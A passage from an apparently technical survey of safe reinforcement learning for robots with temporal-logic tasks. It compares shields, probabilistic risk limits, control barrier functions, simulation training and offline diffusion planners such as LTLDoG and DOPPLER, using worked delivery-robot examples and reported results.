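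That share understates the labour, because somebody has to watch the other steps as well. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, call this the "human bottleneck" and say that constant vigilance is tiring and costly, which limits how long and at what scale the robot can train. Having a supervisor makes exploration safer but adds an expense, which is considerable at 250 hours per policy.

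An operator can prevent a failure only by seeing it in time to stop it, as when a gripper starts to open in the wrong place. A wheel that slips at the top of the stairs may give no such warning. Rescues can also distort what the robot learns. If the operator catches the delivery robot before every fall and guides it to the shelf, the robot's table records safe crossings. Unless the learner counts each rescue as a failure, it will learn that the short route is safe and take it when nobody is watching.

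### Harm that cannot be undone

The owner of the delivery robot can accept 50 falls during training if there is enough money to pay for them, but no budget makes 50 collisions with pedestrians or 50 wrong doses of a drug acceptable. Most learning algorithms rely on resets to an initial state, which don't exist in driving or medicine because nobody can undo a person's injury. A robot that learns about a danger only by having accidents can't avoid the first one, so even the minimum number of accidents needed to detect the danger is too high where a single violation is unacceptable.

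Machines that are merely rare or costly raise a similar problem. Lupu and colleagues list fusion plasma control, balloon navigation and gravitational wave detectors among the successes of reinforcement learning in the physical world, and note that researchers in such work have often trained policies in simulation before deploying them. This approach depended on experts who knew which parts of the physics the simulation had to include.

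### When online learning is "expensive or even unsafe"

Researchers often justify learning from recorded data by saying that trial and error can be expensive or unsafe. Feng, Luan and colleagues (2024) write in *LTLDoG* that existing methods for LTLf tasks can lead to "expensive or even unsafe interactions", and Meng and Yin (2026) use the phrase "expensive or even dangerous" in *LTLDiff*. Neither paper measures the expense or counts accidents, so the claim needs other evidence.

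That evidence is mixed on whether learning by trial and error takes a lot of time or labour. A small robot that resets itself can learn one skill in an hour, but a policy that needs millions of steps takes far more work to train, and so does one that needs many fewer steps if a person has to reset every episode. Most methods for many formulae also take a lot of time or labour, because they depend on practising a large variety of tasks.

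The safety of online learning depends less on the algorithm than on the consequences of a violation. Q-learning with the same settings could train a 1.2 kg walking robot on a laboratory floor or a heavy delivery robot beside an open stairwell. A mistake by the walking robot is unlikely to hurt anyone, while the harm done by the delivery robot depends on its exploration rate and the number of people on the stairs.

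Neither complaint applies in an accurate simulator, because a simulated fall breaks nothing and a simulated reset takes no one's time. Mitta and colleagues accept that methods without protection during training suit systems that can be simulated accurately. The falls and captures in the grids and games above were all simulated and harmless. Feng and colleagues themselves trained the models for their robot dog in simulation, on laser-scanned maps of two rooms, before running 96 trials on the real machine.

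The objective determines how accurate the simulator must be. If the robot maximises satisfaction probability alone, it learns the right route for a building with h = 0.1 from a simulator with h = 0.01, because any risk makes the long route better. With a discounted reward, the same error can lead it to learn the wrong route, as happened with the robot on the slippery floor. If the simulator leaves out falls, both routes satisfy the formula with probability 1, so a robot with any preference for speed will go past the stairs, with no violations in training but a fall on one in ten real trips.

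Somebody therefore has to find out that a fall is possible, and perhaps how likely it is, before building the simulator. If the only way is to send the robot past the stairwell and count the falls, the measurement itself causes the same 15 or so falls. The designers can at least stretch a net across the stairwell first. If a sensor in the net supplies the label w, they can count the falls without breaking anything, and the robot can also train in the building itself.

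## Blocking dangerous actions during training

A shield is a component between the agent and its surroundings that blocks or replaces any action too likely to break a safety requirement. It can stop a robot from going over the edge of a stairwell, whereas a net only limits the damage from the fall. The agent learns by trial and error among the actions that remain. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea from program verification, where shields correct the output of finished programs.

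### Building a shield

The designer builds the shield before the robot moves, in four steps:

1. The designer writes the safety requirement as a formula, here G ¬w, and translates it into an automaton.
2. The designer writes an abstraction of the surroundings. This is a second automaton, which lists the observations that can follow each action. It has no probabilities, and the observations can be as coarse as "near the stairwell".
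3. A program combines the two automata into a game. In each round the environment picks any observation the abstraction allows, and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if it ever breaks the safety formula. The program finds the winning region, which contains the states from which the agent can avoid losing for ever, whatever the environment does.
4. During training, the shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the game in the winning region.

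To find the winning region, the program starts with every state in which the agent has not yet lost. It then repeatedly removes states from which the environment can force the game out of the set, until nothing changes. The shield can therefore intervene while a violation is still avoidable. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car heading for a cliff must slow down long before it reaches the edge.

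Their main worked example is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while a valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states, and the resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. From 93 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 99, but from 94 they would bring it to 100. The agent's task is to save energy without being told how the heater's consumption depends on the water level, and the shield does not need this information either.

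A shield of this kind can enforce only safety formulae. The delivery formula also contains a liveness requirement, so the designer gives the shield G ¬w and leaves the delivery to the reward. The abstraction has to record that the short route can end at the shelf or in the stairwell. Since the environment could pick the stairwell, the shield blocks the short route for every h above 0, so the robot never falls but also never learns what h is.

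Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and the observations so far, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next. A more detailed abstraction rules out more of these environments, so the shield can permit more actions.

### Offering safe actions or correcting the choice

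The shield can act before or after the agent chooses. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. The agent needs no information about a post-posed shield, so a designer can add one to a policy that has already finished training.

With a post-posed shield, the designer has to decide what the agent learns from a rejected choice. Suppose the robot picks the short route and the shield sends it down the corridor instead. The agent can record a penalty for the short route and learn to avoid it without ever falling. Or it can credit the short route with the reward that followed the replacement, so that both routes end up with the same value in the table. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may contain unsafe actions in either case, so the shield has to stay on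 after training.

The agent can also give the shield a ranked list of several actions, and the shield picks the first safe one. If the shield rejects the first two, the agent can update three table entries after a single move. In a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for rejected ones found the shortest path.

The usual convergence proofs still hold with a shield. The environment and the shield together form another MDP, so an algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges here, provided that the agent can observe the shield's state and that a post-posed shield's rule for replacing actions stays fixed during training. The agent converges to the best policy the shield permits, which may be worse than the best policy without a shield.

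In the experiments, shields also tended to speed up learning. A simulated car used a deep Q-network to learn to drive around a block. The only input to its shield was which walls were less than 60 pixels away. The shielded car never crashed. The unshielded car earned increasing reward but was still crashing at the end of training. Computing the shields took at most 2 seconds in the grid worlds, the car scenario and the water tank. All these environments were simulated, and the designers knew them well enough to write a correct abstraction.

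### Allowing some risk

A shield that blocks every action that could cause an accident may leave a real robot with no permitted actions, since almost any movement could go wrong. A probabilistic shield instead permits an action if its risk is below a limit. Hasanbeig and colleagues mention an extension of the 2017 work that uses a probabilistic model checker to calculate the probability of a violation after each action, assuming the agent then acts as safely as it can.

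At the dock, the short route has a risk of 10% and the long route a risk of 0%. A shield with a limit of 5% blocks the short route, and one with a limit of 20% allows it. Under the 20% shield, a robot that learns from a discounted reward with γ = 0.95 learns to prefer the short route, as it did without a shield, and falls on one trip in ten. The shield is working correctly, because a 10% risk is within its limit.

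A limit on the risk of each action can be stricter or looser than a limit on the risk of the whole policy. The coin toss between the two routes met the earlier requirement to avoid the stairwell with probability 0.95, but the 5% shield never lets the robot take the short route. The shield is too lenient, however, if a trip has ten places where the robot can take either a shortcut with a 4% risk or a safe detour. It allows each shortcut because it calculates the risk as if the robot will take only detours afterwards. A robot that takes all ten shortcuts falls with probability 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. To limit the risk of the whole trip, the designer has to give the shield a risk budget that shrinks with every risky action.

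Tasks without an end also need a time limit. A patrol with even a small risk on every lap is certain to fail eventually, so a shield that calculates risk over an infinite time blocks every lap. A shield that calculates risk over only one lap allows a 1% risk on each lap, which gives the robot a 63% chance of falling within 100 laps.

A shield can also check whole skills, such as "go to the shelf by the short route", instead of single movements. The designer then needs only one risk figure per skill. But if the shield checks a skill only at the start, it can't intervene when the robot finds a wet floor halfway through.

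If the designer knows only that h lies in some interval, a robust shield uses the upper end. With an interval from 0.02 to 0.15, the 20% shield still admits the short route and the 5% shield still blocks it. A 12% shield blocks it too, although the true risk of 0.1 is within the limit. Narrowing the interval would require collecting more data.

### Estimating the danger along the way

Some methods start with a rough model of the robot's movements and improve it during training. Hasanbeig and colleagues' 2020 method, Cautious RL, is modelled on how a trainee helicopter pilot learns, by hovering briefly, landing, and gradually attempting more. The agent starts with a belief about where each action leads, which may be wrong, and can see the labels of nearby states. It uses both to work out a "safe padding", the set of actions in each state that it considers safe to explore.

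Cautious RL uses two learners. The optimistic one uses ordinary Q-learning, with a reward derived from the LTL formula. The pessimistic one estimates the risk of each action over the next few steps and removes any action whose risk reaches a critical value. On the first visit to a state, the pessimistic learner allows only the safest action and looks as far ahead as the agent can observe. As visits to that state increase, it allows more actions and looks fewer steps ahead.

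In the slippery grid described earlier, the agent could see two cells ahead and assumed that it always moved as intended, although it did so only 85% of the time. Safe padding reduced the share of training episodes that ended in an unsafe state from 36.48% to 0%, and learning converged after 170 episodes instead of 500. In Pacman, safe padding reduced the share of episodes that ended in capture from 52.69% to 10.77%, which is still more than 2,000 captures in 20,000 episodes.

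The 0% result depended partly on knowledge the agent was not supposed to have. Hasanbeig and colleagues deliberately set the critical value to 0.82, close to the grid's figure of 0.85, and say that the value should be conservative when the environment is unknown. A value of 0.82 would be far too high for an ordinary risk limit, but it makes more sense here because the pessimistic learner overestimates the risk. Its estimates are based on the agent choosing the most dangerous actions after the current one.

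Mitta and colleagues build on this work and assume the opposite, that the safest available actions follow. They also take into account how uncertain the agent is about the risk. For each action, the agent keeps a count of every possible outcome, starting from numbers that represent its initial belief. With x falls and y safe crossings, the expected risk of the short route is x/(x + y), and the variance of the agent's belief is

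V = xy / ((x + y)²(x + y + 1)).

The agent then calculates

Φ = x/(x + y) + √(V C/(1 − C)).

Cantelli's inequality lets the agent conclude, with confidence at least C, that the risk is at most Φ. The agent takes an action only if Φ is within the limit.

Suppose the delivery robot starts with counts of 1 fall and 12 safe crossings. Its expected risk is 0.077, but at C = 0.9, Φ is 0.29, so a limit of 20% blocks the short route. At C = 0.5, Φ is 0.15 and the same limit allows it. Mitta and colleagues start with a high C and lower it towards 0 as the agent visits a state more often, so that the agent can eventually try actions it is unsure about. But the robot visits the dock on every trip, so after enough trips by the long route, C will be low enough to allow the short route, although the robot has learned nothing new about it.

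If no action meets the limit, the agent picks one with the lowest expected risk. The table gives Mitta and colleagues' results for the bridge-crossing task with five possible moves, averaged over ten agents.

| Initial belief about movement | Risk limit | Episodes | Crossings | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
| None | 1% | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| Vague | 1% | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
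| Accurate | 1% | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| Accurate | 0.33% | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 |

For agents with no initial belief, the stricter limit made training more dangerous. They failed in 28% of episodes under the 1% limit and in 11% under the 33% limit. At 1%, every action looked too risky as soon as the agent saw an unsafe cell. It had no basis for choosing the safest action, so it picked one at random and, if that did not bring it closer to danger, repeated it on every later visit. One agent chose to stay where it was and left the cell only when it slipped.

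Agents with a vague belief failed less often than those with an accurate one because they overestimated the danger. They put the risk of slipping into a neighbouring unsafe cell at 6.25%, when it was 1%, so they kept one cell further away. Agents with the accurate belief regularly walked beside unsafe cells, which the 1% limit allowed, and sometimes slipped into them.

### Barriers for continuous movement

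A robot that moves continuously has no list of actions to cross out. Li and Belta (2019), in *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions*, instead limit how fast it may approach a boundary. A control barrier function is positive where the robot is safe and falls to 0 at the boundary. For the stairwell, it could be the distance d between the robot and the edge. The robot may choose any movement for which

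d′ + kd ≥ 0,

where d′ is the rate at which the distance changes and k is a positive constant. With k = 0.5 per second, the robot may approach the edge at 1 metre per second from 2 metres away, but at only 0.1 metres per second from 20 centimetres. The permitted speed falls to 0 at the edge, so the robot never crosses it.

At each step the agent proposes a movement, and an optimisation program adds a small correction that makes the movement meet this condition. To predict how d will change, the program needs equations for the robot's own motion, but not for the rest of the environment.

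Li and Belta derive some of the barriers from the task automaton. The automaton's current state may have transitions to a failed state, and the program keeps the robot away from the regions that trigger them, so these barriers change as the task progresses. They also suit a policy trained for many formulae, because a bay may be the goal of one task and a place to avoid in another. A permanent ban like G ¬w is simpler, since one shield can serve all 200 delivery formulae.

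One test of the method used a simulated vehicle that had to visit two regions in order without leaving a channel, while avoiding two moving obstacles. With the barrier, the vehicle never left the channel, even at the start of training. The barrier didn't cover the obstacles, because the program had no equations for their movement, so the vehicle had to learn from a reward to avoid them. Vehicles without the barrier stayed further from the obstacles, because they could leave the channel to get away.

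A barrier can fail if the equations of motion it relies on are inaccurate. The delivery robot falls because it sometimes slips, and a barrier based on equations that leave out slipping would let it drive slowly along the very edge. The designer could measure d from a line some distance before the edge, but choosing that distance requires knowing how far the robot can slip.

### A promise for every episode

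Aksaray and colleagues restrict exploration so that the agent complies with its formula from the first episode. Their formulae have deadlines, such as "reach the pickup point within 20 steps". The agent can explore freely while it has time to spare, but must head for the goal when time runs short.

The likely transitions, which the designer must know beforehand, are those with a probability of at least 1 − ε. Suppose the robot is d intended moves from completing the task and has k steps left. If an unintended move adds at most one to the distance, the robot can afford up to (k − d)/2 of them, rounded down. By always heading for the goal, it therefore succeeds with probability at least

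Σ k!/(i!(k − i)!) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᵏ⁻ⁱ,

where the sum runs over i from 0 to that maximum. For d = 5 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.59 with 5 steps left, 0.85 with 7 and 0.95 with 9. Before training, the algorithm removes every action whose worst outcome could push the bound below the required level. If no action remains in some state, the agent heads for the goal.

With a required probability of 0.7, their simulated delivery drone satisfied the formula in 85.3% of 400,000 episodes. With Q-learning that gave rewards only for satisfying the formula, the figure was 35.8%, because the drone failed so often early in training.

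The drone's moves went wrong 10% of the time. When the designers cautiously assumed an error rate of 20% instead, the success rate rose from 83.9% to 99.0%, but the average reward from monitoring near the end of training fell by about a third, from 193.9 to 130.6.

The method guards against missed deadlines but not falls, because its proof assumes that the agent can still reach the goal after any unintended move. A robot that had fallen down the stairs could not reach the goal, so the designer would need a separate shield for the stairwell.

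### Practising on past failures

The methods described so far all need some advance information about the danger. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (Ji and Filieri, 2023) tries to reduce violations without any. The agent explores freely and records what happens. A statistical test tracks how often it enters unsafe states and interrupts exploration when the rate is probably above the limit.

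A program then groups the visited states into a small abstract MDP, keeping every state known to be unsafe in an unsafe group. It extracts counterexamples, the smallest parts of this MDP in which the agent can exceed the permitted risk. The agent practises in simulations of these parts, built from its own recorded moves, and receives a penalty whenever it reaches an unsafe state. It then returns to the real environment.

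The simulation lets the robot learn more from each accident. Suppose the delivery robot has fallen once, its entry for the short route is 0, the learning rate is 0.1 and the penalty is 1. Ten replays of the fall lower the entry to −0.65 without another real fall. Since every complete run in a counterexample ends in an unsafe state, the replays make the route seem worse than it is. The method never blocks an action, so later crossings can correct the estimate, but they risk more falls.

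Ji and Filieri claim in their abstract that their method has an average of 40.3% fewer safety violations than standard Q-learning and deep Q-networks, but their results show a smaller reduction. Their table shows that 40.3% is the average relative increase in the safety rate.

| Environment | Standard safety rate | Guided safety rate | Relative increase in safety rate | Relative drop in violations |
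|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete grid | 0.299 | 0.572 | 91% | 39% |
| Frozen lake | 0.339 | 0.443 | 31% | 16% |
| Continuous grid | 0.548 | 0.687 | 25% | 31% |
| Mars rover | 0.681 | 0.775 | 14% | 29% |

Violations fell by about 29% on average, but the guided agent still had a violation rate of 43% on the discrete grid, where the limit was 20%. It started with no knowledge, so it could discover an unsafe state only by entering it.

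### Where the knowledge comes from

To build a shield for the delivery robot, somebody must know that the short route can end in the stairwell and, if the shield is probabilistic, roughly how often. A model-free agent has neither piece of information. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for this knowledge the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable because nobody could otherwise say which actions to allow.

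The robot could try to get this knowledge by sampling. Suppose the shield should allow the short route only when the robot is 95% confident that the risk is within the shield's limit. By the earlier calculation for detecting a fall, this takes 59 crossings without a fall for a limit of 5%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. With h = 0.1, the robot would fall about 6 times on average in 59 crossings. Even on an acceptable route with h = 0.0005, half the stricter limit, the robot has a 78% chance of falling at least once in 2,995 crossings. The shield would also have to allow these crossings before anyone knew that they were safe.

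One reply is that the designer needs to know only the part of the environment that matters for safety. Hasanbeig et al. and Mitta et al. object that shields require the agent to observe the whole MDP, but this is too strong a criticism of the 2017 method. Its water tank shield ignores energy use, and its car shield ignores almost everything except nearby walls. For the delivery robot, a floor plan that shows the stairwell would be enough to block the short route. This reply works best for dangers that stay in one place. People on the stairs are harder to describe in advance, and a cautious abstraction of their behaviour may let them appear anywhere.

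Another reply is that the knowledge can be inaccurate as long as it errs towards caution. Mitta and colleagues' agents were safest when they overestimated their chance of slipping, and Aksaray and colleagues' drone succeeded more often when its designers did the same. The harm from too much caution depends on the alternatives. A designer who wrongly believes that h is 0.3 adds three steps to each trip, because the robot takes the long route. If the short route were the only one, the same mistake would stop all deliveries.

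The samples can also come from a safer source, such as a simulator or a route with a net across the stairwell. A simulator can supply thousands of crossings, but these narrow the interval around the simulator's value of h, which may differ from the value in the real building. A robust shield must therefore add a margin for errors in the simulator, and the size of that margin cannot be determined by running more simulated crossings.

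These replies show that shielded learning is practical when people already understand the danger. The agent can still learn its task model-free, discovering travel times, energy use and rewards by trial and error. But its safety during exploration comes from a partial model that someone else supplies. The shield does not protect a robot from dangers nobody has thought of, such as a floor that becomes slippery after cleaning.

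### How shields go wrong

A wrong abstraction can turn off a game-based shield. Alshiekh and colleagues' construction counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction. Suppose a burst of water takes the tank above 99 litres, which is impossible under the abstraction. The game moves to a state in which the agent can no longer lose, and the shield permits every action from then on. A designer can use the same event to trigger an alarm and stop the machine. Other mistakes produce no such signal. For example, if the floor plan leaves out a second stairwell and the robot has no sensor for it, the shield will not register a fall there.

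A shield may also have no safe action to allow. This cannot happen with a game-based shield if the abstraction is correct and the game starts in the winning region, where every state has at least one safe action. If the game starts outside that region, the designer has to weaken the formula or change the robot. With a probabilistic shield, every action may exceed the risk limit, as might happen if the robot were already sliding towards the stairs. The shield therefore needs a fallback, such as Mitta and colleagues' rule of choosing the action with the lowest expected risk. If instead the robot were safe at the dock but the long route also had a 6% risk, a 5% shield would keep it at the dock for ever.

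Strict limits can prevent learning even when a good policy would meet them. Mitta and colleagues note that an agent may never try the best action because its initial belief makes that action seem too risky. They consider this intended behavior, since any guarantee of safety means leaving some states unexplored. The designer can loosen the limit or provide a better initial belief, and in their experiments the better belief led to far fewer failures.

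A policy trained with a shield can be dangerous once the shield is removed. If the robot's table credited the short route with the reward of its safe replacement, both routes have the same value. Without the shield, a robot that breaks ties at random takes the short route on half its trips and falls on 5% of them. With a preemptive shield, the entry for the short route never changes during training. When that shield is removed, the robot keeps to the long route if the entry started at 0, but switches to the short one if it started at 1.

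Adding a shield only after training can also cause a robot to fail at its task. Li and Belta tested all their vehicles with the barrier on. Those that had trained without it succeeded less often, because some had learned to leave the channel to avoid obstacles or reach a goal, and now got stuck at its border. It is safest to use the same shield in training and in operation, and to treat it as part of the robot.

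| Method | Knowledge needed beforehand | Guarantee during training | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game-based shield of Alshiekh and colleagues | Every safety-relevant outcome of each action, without probabilities | No violation if the abstraction is correct | Blocks anything that might lead to a violation |
| Probabilistic shield | Transition probabilities, or upper bounds on the risk | Each permitted action is within the limit if the probabilities or bounds are correct | Small risks add up over a run |
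| Cautious RL of Hasanbeig and colleagues | Rough belief about movement, nearby labels, critical value | None for a finite number of episodes | Can change the final policy, still allowed captures in Pacman |
| Bayesian estimates of Mitta and colleagues | Initial belief about movement, nearby labels, risk limit | Approximate confidence that an action's risk is within the limit | Can get stuck with a strict limit and a poor initial belief |
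| Control barriers of Li and Belta | Equations of the robot's motion, safe region | Stays in the safe region if the equations are correct and a correction exists | Can get stuck at the border, needs careful tuning |
| Deadline method of Aksaray and colleagues | Possible transitions, and which are likely | Required success probability in every episode | Less reward, and no cover for failures that cannot be undone |
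| Counterexample guidance of Ji and Filieri | None, apart from a label once the agent enters an unsafe state | None | Violations continue while the agent discovers the dangers |

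## Learning from recorded data or in simulation

A robot can avoid exploring the real building in two ways. It can learn by trial and error in a simulator, where falls are harmless, and then use the finished policy in the real building. This is only useful if the simulator contains the real building's dangers. The other way is offline reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns from recordings of earlier trips without trying anything new. It is only useful if the recordings contain the behaviour the task needs.

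### Separating safety from progress

Engineers can model the robot and its surroundings in a simulator, train a policy there, and load it onto the real robot. The learning can still be model-free, because the agent only samples the simulator, without access to its probabilities. In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (NeurIPS 2025), Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi trained policies for 5 million steps in about 30 minutes on one graphics card. At one step per second, a real robot would need 58 days for the same training.

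Their method, ACQL, reads a safety condition and a progress condition from each state of the task automaton. The safety condition must stay true to avoid a state from which the task cannot succeed, and the progress condition must become true for the automaton to move on. In the delivery automaton, the safety condition is ¬w both before and after the robot reaches the shelf, while the progress condition changes from p to b. The method works for any formula that a deterministic Büchi automaton can express, which includes the delivery and patrol formulae but not FG p.

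The agent learns a separate value function for each condition. Qʳ estimates the discounted reward. Qᶜ estimates the smallest safety margin from now on, where the margin c is positive in safe positions and negative in unsafe ones. The agent picks the action with the highest Qʳ among those with Qᶜ above 0. After each move, it corrects Qᶜ(s, a) towards

γᶜ min{c, Qᶜ(s′, a′)} + (1 − γᶜ)c,

where a′ is the action its policy picks in the next state s′, and γᶜ is a discount factor for safety. The minimum carries a future violation back to the actions that led to it.

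A low γᶜ makes the agent miss dangers more than a few steps away. Suppose the margin is 0.5 everywhere except in the stairwell, where it is −0.5, and the robot is certain to fall in k steps. Qᶜ then settles at 0.5 − (γᶜ)ᵏ. With γᶜ = 0.8, this is negative only within 3 steps of the fall, and with γᶜ = 0.98, within 34 steps. Manganaris and colleagues raise γᶜ from 0.8 to 0.98 during training. Their convergence proof requires γᶜ to approach 1, but they found they had to stop slightly below 1 to learn accurate safety values.

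The agent also learns from failed attempts through hindsight experience replay. If the robot sets out for the shelf but ends up at the bay, the program changes the goal in the recording to the bay and adds the reward for reaching it. The robot can then learn from the attempt how to get to the bay.

Manganaris and colleagues tested ACQL on a simulated point that moves in a plane, a quadcopter and a four-legged walker. They compared it with two earlier methods. The Logical Options Framework learns one skill per subgoal and penalizes each unsafe step by 1,000. The other uses a reward machine with counterfactual replay and extra rewards for progress, and ends the episode at a violation. They trained each method five times per task, and the table gives the average success rate over the three robots.

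| Task | ACQL | Logical Options | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit two places in order | 94% | 96% | 0.4% |
| Visit two places in any order | 97% | 90% | 21% |
| Reach a place, never enter a region | 93% | 8% | 3% |
| Avoid a region until the first of two places | 82% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Patrol two places, never enter a region | 74% | 0% | 0% |

When there was no region to avoid, the Logical Options Framework did about as well as ACQL, so ACQL's main advantage is safety. Training was not always reliable. On the fourth task, the moving point had a mean success rate of 60% over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 54.8 points, which is possible only if three runs produced a policy that always succeeded and two produced one that never did.

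Further tests showed that both main ideas were necessary. Without hindsight replay, average success fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. When the agent instead estimated the total cost of future violations, as constrained methods usually do, success on the tasks with a region to avoid fell from 75.4% to 4.6%.

ACQL does not protect the robot during training. In about 10% of steps it explores with a random action, chosen without regard to either value function, which makes about 500,000 random actions in 5 million steps. The final policy can also take risks. Manganaris and colleagues say that it never breaks the safety condition if that is possible, but the constraint applies to the expected smallest margin. With margins of 0.5 and −0.5 and h = 0.1, the short route has an expected smallest margin of

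0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4,

which is above 0, so ACQL permits it. The claim does hold when each action has only one possible outcome.

### An arm in a storage cabinet

Manganaris and colleagues also used ACQL to control a UR5e, an industrial arm with six joints. The arm had to reach three points in order inside a cabinet without touching the walls or the table. They trained the policy entirely in a simulator whose geometry matched the real cabinet exactly. Each action moved the gripper in one of six directions. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated test runs. They report that it also succeeded on the real arm, but do not give the number of real runs.

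Sixteen successes are weak evidence of safety, even in the simulator. A policy that fails in 17% of runs has a 5% chance of succeeding 16 times in a row. The cabinet was also a favourable case for transfer, because its walls do not move and the designers could measure every surface the arm might hit. Manganaris and colleagues leave larger differences between simulator and reality, and tasks where the robot cannot observe everything relevant, to future work.

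### When the simulator leaves out the danger

An exact floor plan would not be enough to simulate the delivery robot's danger, which comes from slipping. In a simulator with h = 0, a robot that prefers speed learns the short route, and ACQL's safety function would not prevent this because every simulated crossing has a margin of 0.5.

The value of h in the simulator does not have to be exact. The long route has the higher value when γ³ > 1 − h, the threshold given earlier, which at γ = 0.99 means whenever h is above 0.030. Training in a simulator with h = 0.05 therefore produces the right policy for a building with h = 0.1, but training with h = 0.02 does not. A designer who is unsure of h can err towards caution, as with a shield, by setting it too high.

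Engineers often vary the simulator's physics at random between episodes so that the policy works under a range of conditions. This helps if the robot can observe the conditions, for instance by sensing a wet floor. Otherwise, the robot must use the same route for every value of h. The expected value of the short route is (1 − h)γ², so only the average h matters. If the simulator draws h uniformly between 0 and 0.04, the average is 0.02 and the robot still learns the short route.

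### Why a formula is hard to learn from recordings

Learning from recorded data doesn't require a simulator, but there are three other difficulties. The reward still depends on the history of the run, but the automaton or formula progression solves this offline as it does online. The program needs only the labels of the recorded states to compute the reward any recording would have earned under any formula.

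Few recordings show any particular task being completed. Suppose a robot has been driving between the building's 20 shelves and 10 bays, choosing each destination at random. Only about one in 900 pairs of successive trips goes first to the required shelf and then to the required bay. However, one trip in 30 ends at that shelf and one in 30 at that bay, so a method that can join pieces of different recordings can use much more of the data.

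The learned policy may also choose actions that the recordings do not contain. Q-learning corrects each entry using the largest entry in the next state, even if nobody recorded that entry's action. If all recorded trips took the long route, the entry for the short route is an untested estimate from the network. A learner that explores would try the route and correct an estimate that was too high, but an offline learner keeps the error and may act on it. Offline methods therefore try to keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

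### LTLDoG: steering a generated path with the formula

LTLDoG plans whole paths with a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove noise that the designer has added to recorded paths. Starting from pure noise, the network can then generate new paths that resemble the recorded ones, including paths that join pieces of different recordings.

To make these paths satisfy an LTLf formula, Feng and colleagues replace the yes-or-no result with a number that is positive if the path satisfies the formula and negative if not. For a circular region with radius r, its proposition's score at each step is r minus the robot's distance from the centre. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" and "always" take the smallest score, and "or" and "eventually" take the largest. For ¬w U p, a path that stays 0.3 metres outside the stairwell and gets 0.2 metres inside the shelf region scores 0.2. If it goes 0.4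 metres into the stairwell on the way, it scores −0.4.

Slightly smoothing the minimum and maximum makes this score differentiable, so the program can calculate how to move each point of the path to raise the score. LTLDoG-S makes this correction after each denoising step. It works with any formula without retraining the diffusion model, but the labels must come from a differentiable calculation. LTLDoG-R instead trains a second network to predict the score from a noisy path and the formula.

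Feng and colleagues trained the diffusion model on public recordings of a ball moving to random goals in three mazes. They generated 200 reach-avoid formulae and used 80% of them to train LTLDoG-R. The table shows success rates on the other 20%, first for the planned path and then for the ball's actual movement. Some formulae could not be satisfied from some starting points, so no method could reach 100%.

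| Maze | No guidance, executed | LTLDoG-S, planned | LTLDoG-S, executed | LTLDoG-R, planned | LTLDoG-R, executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 34% | 83% | 57% | 58% | 52% |
| Medium | 10% | 68% | 29% | 43% | 31% |
| Large | 12% | 67% | 25% | 58% | 39% |

LTLDoG-S produced more plans that satisfied the formula, but the ball often could not follow them. Feng and colleagues suggest that its corrections push paths away from those in the data, for example through a wall. LTLDoG-R learns from noisy versions of recorded paths, so its corrections tend to stay closer to possible movements.

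Safety also depends on how the ball follows a plan. In a task with three blocks to avoid, 99% of LTLDoG-S's plans were safe, but with the ordinary controller the ball avoided the blocks in only 73% of runs. A controller that made the ball reach each planned point before heading for the next raised this to 91%. For LTLDoG-R, the rate rose from 92% to 99.6%. An earlier method that adds control barrier functions to a diffusion model planned safely 99% of the time, but only 12% of its runs with the ordinary controller were safe.

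Feng and colleagues print the constraint for this task as G ¬(p_L ∧ p_M ∧ p_R), which forbids only being in all three blocks at once. The blocks don't overlap, so every path satisfies the printed formula. Yet only 11% of unguided runs satisfied the constraint, so the results must refer to the intended formula, with "or" in place of "and".

In a second environment, a simulated arm had to push a T-shaped block into place while keeping its tip out of certain regions. The 206 expert demonstrations were not varied enough, so the team rotated and mirrored them and let an existing policy complete the pushes, which produced 6,686 recordings. Guidance then raised the share of runs that obeyed the avoidance rule from 35% to 86%, although the block was placed slightly less accurately.

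The robot dog's recordings came from ordinary navigation software, which drove a simulated dog to random places for 260,000 steps in one room and 308,000 in the other. The experiment therefore tested transfer from simulation as well as learning from recordings. The real dog followed plans from LTLDoG-S in 24 runs per room, and satisfied the formula in 22 runs in one room and 23 in the other. None of the runs with unguided plans satisfied it. The team had selected the plans for feasibility before the runs. Without this selection, 86% of LTLDoG-S's plans satisfied their formula in simulation.

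### DOPPLER: choosing one short skill at a time

LTLDoG plans the whole path before the robot moves, so it cannot react if something pushes the robot off course. *Diffusion Meets Options* (Feng, Luan and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with DOPPLER, which generates short pieces of path and chooses the next one after each is finished.

Each piece, called an option, consists of k actions and the positions that follow them. The program trains a value function as follows:

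1. It picks a random piece of a recording and a random formula, which may be one that the robot has already partly completed.
2. It progresses the formula through the labels of the piece. The reward is 1 if the formula becomes true, −1 if it becomes false, and 0 otherwise.
3. The diffusion model generates several options that could follow.
4. The program corrects the value of the recorded piece towards its reward plus γᵏ times the value of the best generated option.

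Any recording can thus serve as training data for any formula, even if the robot was doing a different task at the time. The diffusion model proposes the options compared in step 4, so they stay close to recorded behaviour.

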